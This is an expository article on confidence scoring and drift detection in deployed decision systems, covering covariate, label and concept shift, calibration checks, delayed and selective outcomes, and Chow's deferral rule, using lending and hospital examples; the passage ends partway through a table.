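# Confidence Scoring and Drift Detection in Deployed AI Decision Systems

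## Why a system that passed its tests can fail later

A decision system consists of software whose model output decides a case or strongly influences the decision, along with the data feeds and people around it. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse loans, hospitals to flag patients who may be falling ill, and public agencies to sort cases. Before a system goes into service, somebody tests it on past cases with known outcomes and approves it based on the results. Monitoring begins after approval and consists mostly of checking whether the system's confidence scores (the probabilities it attaches to its own outputs) still match what happens, and looking for drift (any change over time in the data or in how the data relate to outcomes).

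A system may still be in use long after it was tested. In consumer lending, according to *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), a bank builds a model to predict defaults using data from a fixed past period, then uses it for a long time with little change. All three models in that paper ranked later borrowers somewhat less well than borrowers from the original period, as expected.

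### From inputs to a decision

Most decision systems are built around a classifier, a function that uses recorded facts about a case to assign it to a class. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, distinguish soft classifiers from hard ones. A soft classifier estimates the probability that a case is positive from the inputs x. A hard classifier returns only the class, usually by comparing an underlying score with a threshold.

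The example from here on is a hypothetical lender whose model takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a probability of default, such as 7%. The lender refuses everyone who scores above 10%. Lending loses money on average when pL exceeds (1 − p)G, where p is the probability of default, L is the loss on a default and G is the profit on a repaid loan. If a default loses nine times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at p = 10%. The lender's decisions therefore depend on the level of the scores as well as their order. If a model ranked applicants perfectly but halved every probability, an applicant with a real risk of 19% would score 9.5% and be approved.

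Suppose the model uses only one input, whether an applicant's debt is low or high relative to income. Of every 100 applicants, 80 have low debt and 20 have high debt. In earlier years, when the lender lent to both groups, 4% of low-debt borrowers and 12% of high-debt borrowers defaulted. The model gives each applicant their group's default rate as a score, so the lender approves applicants with low debt and refuses those with high debt.

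### Three ways the distribution can change

Write y = 1 for a default and y = 0 for repayment. The test data come from one joint distribution P(x, y), which fixes how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. Conventional performance guarantees, as *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes, hinge on the belief that cases in use come from that same distribution. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

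P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The joint distribution of loan applicants and outcomes can be split into two factors in two ways. The first split uses the mix of applicants and the default risk for each kind of applicant. The second uses the overall share of defaulters and the characteristics of defaulters and of borrowers who repay. In the standard types of drift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same split stays fixed.

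- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not.
- **Label shift:** P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not.
- **Concept drift:** P(y|x) changes in a way that a new overall default rate would not by itself produce.

| Lender's applicants | Share with high debt | Default rate, low debt | Default rate, high debt | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 20% | 4% | 12% | 5.6% |
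| After covariate shift | 50% | 4% | 12% | 8.0% |
| After label shift | 21.4% | 8.1% | 22.5% | 11.2% |
| After concept drift | 20% | 11% | 12% | 11.2% |

Covariate shift would occur if the lender started advertising on a debt-advice website. If half its applicants then had high debt, refusals would jump from 20% to 50%, but each score would still mean what it meant at approval. Real models are less safe than this simplified one because, as González and colleagues point out, a classifier may have learned poor probabilities for kinds of input that were scarce in training, and covariate shift can make those inputs common.

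Label shift is easiest to picture in medicine, where Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the example of flu: its prevalence rises and falls with the season while its symptoms stay the same. For the lender, suppose a rival gets better at turning away people who will default, and they apply here instead. On paper they resemble earlier defaulters. There are just twice as many of them. By Bayes' rule, if π is the old default share and π′ the new one, every applicant's odds of default grow by the same factor:

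new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

A rise from 5.6% to 11.2% makes that factor about 2.13. In the lender's fuller model, an applicant with a score of 7% would now have a risk of 13.8% and would still get the loan. This is why González and colleagues treat label shift as changing P(y|x) too, even though what it means to be a defaulter has not changed. The applicants stay in the same order, and the same correction would fix all the scores.

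No common correction helps with the last row, where the region's largest employer has closed and the closure has mostly affected people with low debt. The inputs look the same as before because the application form asks for last year's income. The model still gives these applicants a 4% chance of default, but 11% of them default. The model doesn't include their employer as a variable. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of such changes in tabular data, the rows and columns that lenders hold, to missing variables and hidden confounders. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example in credit scoring.

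It is seldom obvious which type of drift has occurred in real data. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on 2013 loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform, and applied them to loans from 2016. The default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. The models ranked the later borrowers as well as the earlier ones, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched the outcomes. Shifting all of a model's scores by the same amount removed roughly 64 to 93% of the mismatch. Label shift would produce this pattern, but the researchers rightly decline to name a cause. The dataset includes only loans with a final outcome, and a recent loan may have had time to default but not to be repaid, so part of the rise could come from how the dataset was compiled.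 Their tests could also have missed subtler changes in P(y|x).

Without outcomes, it is harder to tell which kind of shift has occurred. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift under the paper's assumptions. Based on the lender's table, if the share of applicants with high debt rises from 20% to 21.4%, the overall default rate would be 5.7% under covariate shift and 11.2% under label shift. The inputs are consistent with both. The two shifts can also occur together, so Tasche (2026) analyses a broader family of shifts in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*.

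Terms for drift in the literature often differ from the ones used here. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, found several terms in use for the same type of drift, and some terms that cover more than one type. "Concept drift", in particular, often means any change in P(x, y).

### Faults in the data feed

Some changes in the data have nothing to do with applicants. Suppose a credit bureau renames the field that holds total debt. The lender's software finds nothing under the old name and fills in zero. Every applicant now counts as low-debt, scores 4% and gets a loan. Although nobody's finances have changed, the share of high-debt applicants appears to drop from 20% to zero, which looks like covariate shift. The default rate among "low-debt" applicants also appears to rise from 4% to 5.6%, which looks like concept drift. A changed unit does similar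 damage. If income starts arriving as a monthly figure instead of a yearly one, every debt ratio becomes twelve times too high and the lender refuses nearly everyone.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true features of a case from the features the pipeline records. In its example, a music-streaming service predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them really will leave. It can also fall because mismatched identifiers stop the software from linking users to their listening records, so it enters zeros for them. The recorded data may look the same in both cases. The first may call for retraining or recalibration, and the second for fixing the identifiers. Similarly, a lender that retrained its model on false zeros in a credit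 bureau's data would build the error into its next model.

Faults like these are common. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) described swapped columns, tables whose headers moved, and a feature that had long lacked values for half its keys. The paper ranks missing and corrupted data as a more frequent problem than slow natural drift. Many of the engineers handled drift by retraining often, in some cases daily, but a lender that waits a year to learn who defaulted cannot do the same.

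### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

Drift also varies in speed, which affects who notices it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) recorded a sudden case involving the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained of too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals that had cancelled routine surgery were left with sicker patients, who might well have warranted more alerts.

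Gradual change is harder to notice. In an example from *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), new kinds of fraud slowly displace the old as more customers receive payment cards with chips, until everyone has one. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measures a loss that can build up over a decade, though a ward would hardly notice it from one week to the next. The study applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019, with a risk threshold of 10%. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it than in the earlier period.

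Seasonal change goes away and comes back. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, class it as recurrent drift and give holiday spending as an example. If the lender compares December's applicants with June's, it will find drift every year, and a model refitted to December's data may be wrong by March.

### Why nothing breaks

When ordinary software fails, it often crashes or returns an error code, and an engineer gets a message. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, observed that machine-learning systems instead "tend to fail silently" on unexpected inputs. A classifier maps any input of the right format to a number between 0 and 1. After the employer closes, its answer of 4% is still within the valid range and arrives on time. *FailureAtlas* (2026), which catalogues faults in the serving of language models, also distinguishes loud failures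 from silent ones that pass every standard health check, and argues that the silent ones persist because nothing flags them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, notes that data corruption and format changes also "silently propagate" through pipelines.

Monitoring inputs alone can mislead, because a change in inputs and a loss of accuracy can each occur without the other. Count a decision as accurate if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. At approval, that holds for 79.2% of applicants (76.8% are low-debt payers and 2.4% are high-debt defaulters). The lender knows that the rule also turns away many people who would have repaid. Now suppose the lender launches a phone app, and the share of applications made by phone rises from 10% to 60%. The model gives that field no weight, and the mix of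 debts and the risks stay the same. A test on the field would report large drift, but accuracy would still be 79.2%. Bayram and colleagues warn that such changes can cause false alarms.

The employer's closure, by contrast, changes how many borrowers default without changing the applicant data. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes changes of concept in which the distribution of the data, excluding outcomes, stays the same. The lender still sees 80 low-debt applicants in every 100, and the scores and number of approvals are unchanged. But accuracy has fallen to 73.6%, and 88 of every 800 loans granted now default, up from 32.

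### Outcomes that come late or never

The lender could find those 88 defaults by waiting for them. Label delay is the time between a decision and the moment its true outcome, or label, is known. This delay varies widely. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, some interviewees who had built recommendation systems learned almost immediately whether a user clicked, while another engineer complained that "feedback is always delayed by at least 2 weeks". Leest and colleagues note that fraud may be discovered only through a later chargeback, and a loan default only months after the lending decision. If the invented lender counts any default within the first year and receives 1,000 applications a month, it will approve 9,600 more loans before the first month's results are complete. With a default rate of 11% instead of 4%, those loans would produce 672 extra defaults. Early missed payments would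 give only partial warning.

Some outcomes never arrive because the decision itself prevents them, a problem known as selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, met the problem while advising a microlending company. He could check the model's rejections of applicants the loan officers had approved, because those loans had repayment data, but he could not check its approvals of applicants the officers had refused. Selective labels also affect training. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) starts from the finding that a model trained only on accepted borrowers performs worse when a lender applies it to all applicants.

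The available checks therefore fall into two groups. Some need only inputs and scores. They test whether each field is present and within a plausible range, whether the mix of applicants resembles the reference data (the earlier data used for comparison), and whether the share of refusals has changed. The lender can run all of these the same day, and they would catch the renamed debt field at once. Engineers use them as stand-ins for accuracy, although Leest and colleagues describe them as weakly correlated with actual performance loss. Other checks need labels, including the error rate, calibration (whether about 7% of applicants given a 7% chance of default do default) and discrimination (whether defaulters score higher than payers). Only these can reveal the employer's closure, and the lender must wait for borrowers to miss payments before they do. They also cover only the people who got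 loans. If the default rate among high-debt applicants fell from 12% to 6%, the lender would go on refusing them, and its own repayment records would not show the mistake.

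## Checking confidence scores against outcomes

A year after granting a batch of loans, the lender knows which borrowers defaulted and can compare the outcomes with the scores it gave at the start. Suppose 1,000 loans have reached that age. Their scores averaged 5%, so the lender expected 50 defaults, but there were 80.

### Comparing the totals

Statisticians call the agreement between the average score and the overall outcome rate calibration-in-the-large. If pᵢ is the score of borrower i, and yᵢ is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, the ratio of observed to expected defaults is:

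O/E = Σyᵢ ÷ Σpᵢ = 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6

A ratio above 1 means the scores were too low, though some of the gap could be luck. Even if every score were right, the number of defaults would vary around 50 with a standard error of √Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), or about 6.9 for scores near 5%. The 30 extra defaults are about 4.4 standard errors, a gap that luck would produce in far fewer than one in a thousand batches. But this calculation assumes that borrowers default independently. If one factory closure put 30 of them out of work, the scores were wrong for this year but may still be right for the next.

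The ratio's meaning for a single applicant is easier to see on the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], the natural logarithm of the odds.

shift = logit(0.08) − logit(0.05) = −2.44 + 2.94 = 0.50

Adding 0.50 to the logit of every score multiplies everyone's odds of default by about 1.65 and raises the average score to roughly 8%. If the scores were widely spread, reaching that average would take slightly more than 0.50. The earlier correction for label shift also multiplied everyone's odds by a single factor, but other kinds of drift can produce the same pattern.

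An applicant with a score of 6.3% has odds of 0.067. Multiplied by 1.65, the odds become 0.111, a risk of 10%. The lender therefore now breaks even at a score of 6.3% but still approves everyone up to 10%. Applicants just under that limit have a real risk of about 15.5%. Since a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, the lender loses, on average, a little over half the profit on a repaid loan each time it lends to one of them. Shoeibi and colleagues recorded a rise in LendingClub's default rate that was also about 0.50 on the logit scale, so a shift of this size is realistic.

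A model that ranks people slightly better can still lead to worse decisions. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2 had 0.771, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment were offered at a predicted risk of 20% or more, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

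### Slope and reliability diagram

The totals can match even if the scores are badly wrong at both ends. To check the spread, an analyst fits a line on the logit scale:

logit P(y = 1) = a + b × logit(p)

The calibration slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, often because a complex model has fitted noise in its training data. For example, if the slope were 0.5 and a score of 5% were correct, borrowers who scored 1% would default at 2.3%, and borrowers who scored 10% would default at 7.1%. The calibration intercept measures calibration-in-the-large, and the analyst estimates it by fixing b at 1 and fitting only a. The lender's intercept is 0.50, which means its scores are too low overall. A negative intercept would mean they are too high.

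The slope and intercept together give a rough diagnosis. As *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* explains, a slope near 1 with an intercept away from 0 means that the level of risk has drifted but the relative weights of the inputs still hold. If the slope has moved away from 1, the weights no longer apply. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, a model for chronic lung disease showed the first pattern on newer data, with a slope of 0.994 and an intercept of 0.283. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked heart arteries that had both faults when tested in Innsbruck, with a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04. It overestimated risk, even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44% of patients) than in the data used to build the model (31%). Comparing prevalence alone would have suggested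 that the model underestimated risk.

A straight line can also miss a curved relationship between scores and outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 don't guarantee good calibration at every level of risk. A reliability diagram, or calibration curve, lets an analyst check for this by sorting cases by score, dividing them into bins, and plotting each bin's average score against its share of positive outcomes. For a well-calibrated system, the points lie near the diagonal. Bins with equal numbers of cases reduce noise, which is why *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* uses them. A smoothed curve doesn't need bins.

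Accurate scores matter most near the decision threshold. *Early Mortality in Reoperative Cardiac Surgery* tested EuroSCORE II, a widely used estimate of the risk of death after heart surgery, on patients having repeat operations. Observed deaths were 1.46 times the predicted number overall, but 2.06 times among patients with scores between 10% and 20%. A surgeon who multiplied every score by 1.46 would still greatly underestimate the risk for patients in that range.

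### Calibration error and the Brier score

Dashboards often reduce the diagram to a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It averages the vertical gaps between the points and the diagonal, weighting each bin by its share of cases:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |ōₖ − p̄ₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in bin k, ōₖ is the share of positive outcomes in that bin, and p̄ₖ is its average score. The lender's scores are too low throughout, so its ECE is about 0.03, or three percentage points. Shoeibi and colleagues treat calibration as poor if the ECE exceeds 0.05 over ten bins, if the intercept is more than 0.5 from zero, or if the slope lies outside 0.8 to 1.25. With 60% more defaults than expected, the lender would pass on ECE but narrowly fail on the intercept. The researchers acknowledge that these cutoffs are rules of thumb, and they chose them for loans with default rates of 13% to 23%.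 A three-point error that is modest at those rates is large for a lender expecting 5% of its loans to default.

The number of bins also affects the result. If a perfectly calibrated model scored 1,000 loans, all near 5%, chance alone would give an average ECE of about 0.55 percentage points with one bin, 1.7 with ten and 6.0 with a hundred, because default rates in small bins stray further from their true values. Wide bins can hide errors by averaging them out. If a bin combines borrowers who scored 2% with an equal number who scored 10%, and both groups default at 6%, the bin's gap is zero. An ECE therefore means little without the number of bins and cases, and an analyst should compare it with what a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same data.

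The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared differences between scores and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. It is useful for comparing two models on the same cases, but harder to interpret for one model over time because it also changes with how common the outcome is. If every borrower had a score of 5% and 5% defaulted, the Brier score would be 0.0475. If 8% defaulted, it would be 0.0745. Only 0.0009 of that rise comes from the scores being three percentage points too low. The rest arises because outcomes are harder to predict when the default rate is nearer to 50%. A model can also appear to improve simply because the outcome has become rarer.

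The Brier score may barely change while calibration gets much worse, so someone who checks only the Brier score may underestimate the benefit of retraining. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) compared a model that was never retrained with one retrained every week. With weekly retraining, the Brier score was 0.113 rather than 0.123, the ECE was 0.031 rather than 0.052, and the calibration intercept was 0.034 rather than 0.321.

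### Errors that cancel between groups

None of these measures can detect an error that cancels out between groups with the same scores. Suppose that, at every score, half of the lender's borrowers are self-employed and default 1.6 times as often as predicted, while the other half are employees and default 0.4 times as often as predicted. The overall ratio is 1, the slope is 1, and every point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal, apart from noise. Yet the lender is approving self-employed people it should refuse and refusing employees it should approve. It can find this error only if it thinks to separate these two groups and calculates the ratio for each. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration for every possible combination of inputs "utopic".

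A model's performance can also diverge between groups after approval. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on operations performed in US Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2013 and tracked the models' performance every quarter through 2023, covering 1.74 million operations. The pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men but stayed stable for women. This narrowed the calibration gap between the sexes, which looks like a gain in fairness, but the accuracy gap widened. About nine in ten operations were on men, so an overall check mostly reflects how well the model works for them.

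### How many outcomes a check needs

Positive outcomes are usually the rarer ones, so their number largely determines how much a check can show. A rough 95% interval for the observed-to-expected ratio is:

(O/E) × exp(±1.96/√O)

The table applies this to lenders with different numbers of loans but the same expected default rate of 5% and the same observed rate of 8%.

| Completed loans | Expected defaults | Observed defaults | Gap in standard errors | Rough 95% interval for the ratio |
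|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| 400 | 20 | 32 | 2.8 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 4.4 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 320 | 8.7 | 1.4 to 1.8 |

With 100 loans, the check is close to useless. Even a perfectly calibrated lender would see eight or more defaults about one time in eight. The interval is also wide, running from scores that are slightly too high to scores less than a third of what they should be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller error, such as a rise in the default rate from 5% to 6%, the lender would need about 3,900 completed loans.

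Medical studies often have too few outcomes to check a risk score precisely. In *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding*, a model for infected heart valves predicted a death rate of 27.3% in later patients, and the observed rate was 34.7%. With only 41 deaths among 123 patients, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths had an interval of 0.93 to 1.88. A heart-surgery centre in Latin America got a more precise estimate by pooling data across years. In *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*, the centre's 117 deaths gave an overall ratio of 2.50, with an interval of 2.09 to 3.00, so EuroSCORE II almost certainly underestimated risk there. But the ratio for 2025 alone was based on nine deaths, and its interval was 1.10 to 4.05. With so few deaths in a year, the centre had little chance of telling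 whether the underestimation was getting worse.

A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. For a precise calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative cases. The lender would need about 4,000 loans to expect 200 defaults. At 800 loans a month, that takes five months, and the last loans take another year to mature. With fewer outcomes, Van Calster and colleagues consider it reasonable to calculate only the intercept and slope. They advise against the popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups cases by risk and returns a p-value, because it has little statistical power and doesn't indicate the size or direction of the error.

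Checking subgroups makes the shortage of data worse. In the 2013 test data of the VA surgery study, the observed-to-expected ratio for deaths was 0.34 lower for women than for men. The interval ran from 0.67 lower to 0.09 higher, so even data from a national health system could not rule out no difference. A small lender that finds "no significant difference" between groups has probably learned very little about whether one exists.

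Frequent checks on small batches also produce a lot of noise. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed the monthly ratio for a model of hospital readmission at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The ratio moved up and down for two and a half years without a significant trend. They warn that small organisations may be unable to tell drift from noise, and suggest that these organisations pool their monitoring. Anyone who tests every month also needs a rule that accounts for repeated testing, such as the control chart in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025).

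### Calibration usually fails before ranking

The best-known example is the original EuroSCORE, a 1990s model that predicts the risk of death from cardiac surgery. *Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013) tracked its performance over 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011. Deaths in hospital fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, but the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% because patients were older and their operations more varied, and the model did not account for surgery becoming safer. The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.37. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so monitoring ranking alone would have missed the problem throughout the decade. Hospitals also used the score to judge surgical results, and by the end an average unit would have appeared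 to have little more than a third of its expected deaths. EuroSCORE II arrived some 13 years after the original (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*).

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from admissions to VA hospitals nationwide in 2003 and tested them on each of the next nine years. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, report that the AUC stayed around 0.75 while the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. All seven models overpredicted risk, and the error grew over time in the regression models but remained small in the random forest and the neural network. Regression does not always drift more, however. In *Performance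 Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which added models of death within 30 days, one form of penalised regression drifted about as little as the random forest. Nor do these results show that machine learning is safe from drift.

The pattern arises because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If surgery becomes safer for everyone, or a recession makes every borrower riskier, the scores become inaccurate but stay in the right order. The AUC falls when the relative importance of the inputs changes, or when the cases become more alike and so harder to separate. Some models are already out of date when they are deployed. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years of training data, the model's calibration will match the middle of that period, not the end.

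Recent studies mostly agree with the older ones. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a VA score that predicts hospitalisation or death within 90 days, using 27.8 million records from 7.2 million veterans. The average prediction was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the outcome rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, mostly when the pandemic began. The AUC was stable, but calibration was poor among the patients at highest risk. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) found that a 2016 model of severe tooth loss ranked people almost as well in 2024, with its AUC falling only from 0.864 to 0.850, but its observed-to-expected ratio fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

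But calibration doesn't always decay steadily. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026) applied an unchanged 2015 score to four later US surveys. The ratio was 0.83 in 2017, 0.92 in 2019, 1.02 in 2021 and 0.90 in 2023. A score corrected after the 2017 survey would have been too low by 2021. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that a model of cardiovascular disease began to overpredict over time, but only slightly. In lending, the evidence is thinner and less uniform. LendingClub's later borrowers fit the pattern, but the default models from the start of the previous section also became somewhat worse at ranking.

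It is also hard to say how much worse calibration fares than discrimination, because a fall of 0.014 in AUC and a fall of 0.22 in a ratio have no common unit. Drift matters if it changes decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts* found that calibration shifted in hospital models of delirium and sepsis without affecting their clinical usefulness. The VA flags patients by percentile rank, so raising or lowering every score would leave the same people flagged. But drift still affected what a flag meant, as the share of patients in the top tenth who were later hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. For a lender with a fixed limit of 10%, a shift in the level of the scores directly changes which loans lose money.

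### Late outcomes

These checks are reliable only when the outcomes are complete. If the lender checks its 1,000 loans after six months, perhaps 40 of the 80 eventual defaults will have happened. Counting every other loan as repaid gives a ratio of 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8, so the scores seem too high when they are much too low. Leaving out unfinished loans can be worse. If 200 borrowers have repaid early, the default rate among finished loans is 40 in 240, or 16.7%, and the ratio is 3.3.

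The safest remedy is to fix a period, such as 12 months, and include only loans for which the full 12 months have passed, regardless of outcome. Survival analysis can also use loans with shorter follow-up. The Kaplan–Meier method counts each case as at risk only while it is being followed. The heart-valve study used this method because nine of its later patients had less than the full 180 days of follow-up. The method assumes that cases with short follow-up have the same risk as the rest.

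An early proxy outcome gives a faster but weaker check. Suppose that in the reference data, 3% of borrowers missed a payment within three months and 5% defaulted within a year. If 4.8% of new borrowers miss a payment within three months, the lender can expect about 8% to default within a year, and it has this forecast nine months before the final outcomes. But the forecast depends on the link between missed payments and defaults staying the same, and a new reminder service or a payment holiday would change that link. The lender should therefore keep comparing the proxy with final outcomes as they arrive. Shoeibi and colleagues note that a recorded default is itself only a proxy for a borrower's real credit risk.

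### Outcomes that the decision hides or changes

Waiting doesn't solve the problem of selective labels, and the check can be misleading even for the people the lender approved. If loan officers turn away some applicants the model would accept, for good reasons the model can't take into account, the remaining borrowers will default less often than their scores predict. The model would then appear to overpredict defaults, even if its scores were right for applicants as a whole.

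The most direct remedy is to approve a few refused applicants at random. If the lender would normally refuse 200 people a month and approves one in 20 of them, it will make 120 such loans in a year. At a 12% risk of default, these loans would lose about as much as 24 repaid loans earn, or only roughly half a percent of the expected profit on the rest of the year's lending. To estimate the default rate among all applicants, the lender counts each of these loans 20 times. This estimate is imprecise. If the real risk had fallen to 6%, the lender would see about seven defaults instead of 14, a gap of only two standard errors, and it would have to wait another year for the last loans to finish. The approach would also harm some borrowers, who would default on loans they would otherwise not have had.

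Where random approval is unacceptable, an organisation can sometimes audit a random sample instead. Fraud investigators can examine 200 payments that the system let through, and a hospital can give a definitive test to some patients with low scores. The sample must be random, because a sample of complaints or suspicious cases would exaggerate the error rate. The audit also depends on the auditors' judgement, and experts can disagree. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe seven expert radiologists who looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. Lenders often use reject inference, which estimates the missing outcomes from a statistical assumption, but they can test the assumption only by observing some real outcomes among people they would have refused.

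In medicine, decisions can change the outcome as well as hide it. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis, and early treatment prevents a third of the cases. The hospital then sees 20 cases instead of 30, so the ratio of observed to predicted cases is 0.67. The model seems to overpredict because doctors acted on its scores. If the hospital lowers the scores to match, future patients like these may fall below the treatment threshold. In the last year that Vanderbilt monitored its readmission model, the ratio may have started to fall, which could mean that the scores were getting worse or that the hospital was preventing more readmissions. Some patients may also have gone to other hospitals, where Vanderbilt's records would miss them.

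Davis, Walsh and Matheny list this feedback among the unsolved problems of monitoring. A hospital could learn what happens without the alert by hiding it from staff for a few randomly chosen patients, but this would put those patients at risk if the alert is saving lives. A safer first step is to record who received treatment because of an alert, and when, so that analysts can at least check whether the missing cases are concentrated among those patients.

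## Using confidence scores to send cases to a person

Comparing scores with outcomes shows how reliable a system was over a batch of past cases. A system can also use a confidence score while it is handling a case, by passing the case to a person if the score is too low. Engineers call this deferral.

Suppose a lender has one model that predicts loan defaults and a second that classes each applicant's payslip as genuine or forged. A member of staff can settle a doubtful payslip case by phoning the employer, but a loan officer can't settle a doubtful default prediction, because no one yet knows whether the applicant will repay.

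### Chow's rule

Let p be the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its more likely answer. A payslip with a 3% chance of being forged is genuine with 97% confidence. Suppose a wrong answer costs the lender 500 on average, in either direction, and a review costs 25. Accepting the model's answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 500, so the lender should defer when:

(1 − p) × 500 > 25, which means p < 0.95

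A review that costs 25 saves a net 25 at 90% confidence, where the expected cost of an error is 50, but loses 15 at 98% confidence, where the expected cost is 10.

This is Chow's rule, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow. He gave the optimal strategy for when the true probabilities are known and analysed the trade-off between errors and deferrals. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general form, which is to defer when the highest probability is at or below 1 − c, where c is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. Here c is 0.05, so staff check every payslip whose chance of being forged is between 5% and 95%.

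The rule depends only on which side of the cut-off a score falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. It treats scores of 96% and 99.9% alike. Calibration therefore matters most near the cut-off, as it does with the lender's loan limit. If payslips scored at 95% are right only 88% of the time, each one the lender accepts costs 60 on average, more than twice the price of a review.

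The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers are wrong with probability r, a deferred case costs 25 + 500r, and the cut-off falls to 0.95 − r. If reviewers make mistakes in 5% of cases, the lender should defer only cases with confidence below 90%. This is probably still too simple, since reviewers may also struggle with the payslips that the model handles poorly.

### Coverage and the error rate on accepted cases

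Two numbers describe how a cut-off performs:

coverage = accepted cases ÷ all cases

error rate on accepted cases = errors among accepted cases ÷ accepted cases

The table shows them for 1,000 payslips, with the total cost of errors and reviews.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Errors among accepted cases | Error rate on accepted cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100% | 52 | 5.2% | 26,000 |
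| 80% | 92% | 22 | 2.4% | 13,000 |
| 95% | 80% | 8 | 1.0% | 9,000 |
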